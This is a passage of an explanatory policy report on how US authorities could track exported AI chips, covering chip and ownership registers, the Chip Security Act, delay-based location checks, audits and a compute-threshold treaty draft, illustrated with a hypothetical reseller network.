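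The register would go out of date at the first resale unless owners had to report it. In June 2025, Grunewald and Tim Fist of the think tank CNAS suggested that BIS require notifications so that it could collect more information on where chips are and who owns them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). An August 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), included a narrower duty for licence holders to notify BIS. As first introduced, the bill required them to report credible information that a chip had been moved, diverted or tampered with. Such reports would help with smuggling, but the register might never record a lawful sale from D to another company.

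Foreign resellers are subject to US export law when they handle American chips, so BIS could require reports from them, but enforcing the requirement is harder. Avellar and Grunewald concede that tracking chips through foreign companies may be impractical without help from those companies' governments, because BIS would need access to company records and sometimes to buildings.

A register could also support spot checks. In their proposal, BIS would pick serial numbers at random and ask the owner to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to meet the deadline. If a share *f* of the chips is missing and BIS requests *n* of them, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is about

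1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If B had sent 1,000 of its 20,000 H200s to China, *f* would be 0.05, and 60 requests would give BIS a 95 percent chance of requesting at least one missing chip. BIS would need about 300 requests to have the same chance of detecting 200 missing chips. Avellar and Grunewald consider the burden small because data centres already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips. At that rate, B would replace 90 chips a year. Sixty requests would add considerably to those replacements but affect only 0.3 percent of B's stock. The embassies would also need secure storage and staff who could recognise a fake.

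Cloud companies would worry about trade secrets, since a register would show how fast each was expanding. BIS already holds similar information in export filings and could apply the same confidentiality rules. But Avellar and Grunewald describe BIS's technology as outdated, which makes the risk of a leak more serious. A list of where most of the world's AI chips are would be valuable to hackers and foreign intelligence services.

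The register would miss chips that smugglers never declare. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the chips alleged to have been diverted or gone missing by the end of 2025 were equivalent to almost 300,000 H100s. That is a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have legally imported or made itself. As of December 2026, the register and general resale reporting were still only proposals.

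### Registers of beneficial owners

A chip register would identify the company that owns a chip, and a register of beneficial owners would identify the people who own or control that company. The United States began to build the second kind of register in January 2024 under the Corporate Transparency Act. Most small companies had to tell the Treasury which individuals owned at least 25 percent of them or exercised substantial control. The Treasury had estimated that a company with a simple structure would spend about $85 on its first report. Police and other authorities could use the information, but it was not open to the public.

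In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners, which left the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there. It doesn't appear to have reversed the exemption since. The change makes it easier to hide behind a small American company that buys and resells chips. It may not matter for a business as large as Aivres, because the original rules already exempted companies with an American office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and more than $5 million in US sales.

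Britain still has a public register, but the European Union's highest court ruled against general public access in November 2022 because it interfered too much with owners' privacy. The registers contain details about individuals, some of whom have reason to fear kidnapping or fraud. For chip exports, a government could meet this objection by giving access only to officials and to exporters checking a large order. Singapore and Malaysia, where D and B are based, already collect beneficial ownership information without opening it to everyone.

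These registers would be of limited use for a quota because they identify individuals, while applying a quota requires identifying which companies belong together. If thousands of shareholders own P, the reports for A and B might name only a senior manager. B's ordinary shareholder list would be more useful because it would show A's 60 percent stake. The list would not show P's contract to run C, and the register would include it only if its definition of control covered the contract and C reported it truthfully.

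### The Chip Security Act

The proposal closest to becoming law concerns the chips' location. The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism" for detecting whether they have gone somewhere they shouldn't. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists several options:

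- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site,
- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls all its chips,
- signals between the chip and a server at a known location, and
- other methods that the Commerce Secretary chooses.

The bill therefore doesn't necessarily require electronic tracking. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits could be predictable, which would give an owner time to move chips before the inspectors arrived. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound, and the Commerce Department could address it by making the visits random.

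By December the bill was part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee chairman whose consent was needed, agreed on 3 December to include it with two other chip bills. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated defence bill on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relies on Bloomberg, reports that the text includes the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass the defence bill within days. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) reports that on 9 December the defence bill still had to go through the House Rules Committee and final votes in both chambers.

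The cost to the government would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. It also estimates that private companies' costs would stay below $214 million a year, but that figure leaves out much of what vendors might spend. The office doesn't count new licence conditions as a cost imposed by the law, because companies have no right to a licence.

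### How precisely a chip can be located

In the electronic version, a server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

maximum distance = 100 km × delay in milliseconds.

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there couldn't respond over fibre in much less than 20 milliseconds. The check is therefore easily precise enough to show that B's chips are still in Southeast Asia.

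It is much less useful over short distances. Johor and Singapore are so close that the difference in delay is a fraction of a millisecond, which an indirect cable route or a slow router can easily hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) accordingly rates the method's precision as relatively low, though it considers the method highly feasible. For chips near a border, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests adding information from internet providers about the messages' route. Licensed H200s inside China pose a harder problem. Their country is not in doubt, but BIS would want to know whether they had moved from A's data centre to another building across town.

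An owner can also cheat by adding a delay, which makes a chip look farther away. This hides the chip's location but should at least arouse suspicion. Making a chip look closer is more dangerous. Ordinary internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so the operator of the check has to allow some extra time, which a faster connection could exploit. If the limit for a chip in Malaysia were 25 milliseconds from Singapore, a chip in Hainan with a direct private cable might pass. More servers near the approved sites would allow a tighter limit. An attacker who took over one of the servers could falsify the measurements.

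Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary location check for the Nvidia H100. They estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which is very little for a company of Nvidia's size. They think BIS could introduce the method within about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years.

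The industry has been more cautious in public than Nvidia reportedly was in private. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The company had already announced a tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the tool lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Its use is optional, so a smuggler can leave it off. Nvidia's location checks will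 reportedly start with Blackwell chips, a generation after the H200.

A chip can't respond to a location check while it is in a box, so these checks miss everything that happens between the factory and the data centre, including the time D's stock spends in its warehouse. They also don't show who owns a chip or who is renting it. If B rents its chips to C over the internet, the checks will still correctly place every chip in Malaysia.

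### Security and foreign sales

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches. A location check doesn't need the ability to read a customer's data or switch off the chip, since its messages can contain only a signature. A buyer can still reasonably worry that the software might have flaws or that a later update could add functions. Independent inspection of the code would help more with flaws than with later updates.

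Vendors also fear losing sales to suppliers that don't track their chips. Supporters reply that location checks would let American companies sell to countries like Malaysia and Indonesia without fear that the chips would go on to China, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. This argument has been stronger since November 2026, when BIS began requiring licences for both countries, because location checks give BIS a reason to approve the licences. The argument won't persuade Beijing, which denounced the three chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

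### Who would do the checking

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year and fewer than 600 staff, who also handle exports of machine tools, chemicals and many other goods. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even that wouldn't fully make up the shortfall, so they propose that private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work, though no accreditation system exists yet.

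Under one of their proposals, exporters would submit an audited report on any customer that bought more than a set number of chips in twelve months. The report would cover the customer's owners, affiliates and sites. A BIS computer system would compare it with licences and shipment records and flag customers with missing reports. Of all the proposals, this comes closest to counting chips by buyer. But C could stay below the threshold by splitting its orders between Nvidia and AMD, unless BIS's system applied the threshold to the two companies' combined sales.

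Inspectors can be deceived too. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. According to the indictment, the group set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers to show inspectors, and one of the men pretended to work for a law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment actually runs. Video inspections cost less, but AI-generated video could make them easier to fake.

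None of these visits would establish who uses a chip. For that, Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing cloud companies' billing records and calculating how much work each customer's chips have done:

operations = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of chips.

If C rented all of B's 20,000 H200s for 30 days and used them at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak rate of 989.5 trillion operations per second, the chips would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Unlike TPP, this total depends on how long the customer uses the chips. Providers would have to share information, as banks do to detect fraud, to find customers that spread their work over several of them. Such audits are intrusive, so Avellar and Grunewald would limit them to large customers.

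### A threshold for clusters

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, have drafted a treaty that would put any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s under international monitoring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would count chips together if they are in the same place or networked to work together.

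The threshold comes to about 253,000 TPP, roughly the capacity of two ordinary AI servers, compared with 12 million TPP in the November 2026 rule on remote access. It would therefore cover many university laboratories as well as large companies. Because the threshold is so low, B would have to spread 20,000 H200s over 1,250 separate sites to keep them outside the agreement, and could no longer use them as one machine.

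Governments wouldn't have to agree on who owned B, a considerable advantage in a treaty between rivals, but they would each have to let inspectors into their data centres. A quota on companies would still require matching the inspectors' figures to owners. No government is known to have adopted the draft.

### What each record shows about B and D

Suppose B has installed its 20,000 H200s in one Malaysian data centre, and D is holding its 10,000 in a Singapore warehouse before selling them to C.

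| Record | B | D |
|---|---|---|
| Licence application | B as the buyer, and its Chinese parent | D as the buyer, and C if D names it |
| US export filing | Only chips shipped from the United States | Only chips shipped from the United States |
| Chip register | 20,000 chips in B's name | 10,000 chips, which move to C's name if D reports the sale |
| Share register | A's 60 percent stake | No link to P |
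| Location check | Chips in Malaysia | Nothing while the chips are in boxes |
| Cloud billing records | Who rents the chips | Nothing, unless D rents them out |
| MIRI's cluster threshold | One large cluster | One large stock, if boxed chips count |

BIS can easily add B to P's total by combining the chip register with the share registers of B and A. Ownership records don't help with D. BIS would need D's sales ledger to learn that D sells only to the group, and since November 2026 it has been able to ask for the ledger as a condition of D's licence.
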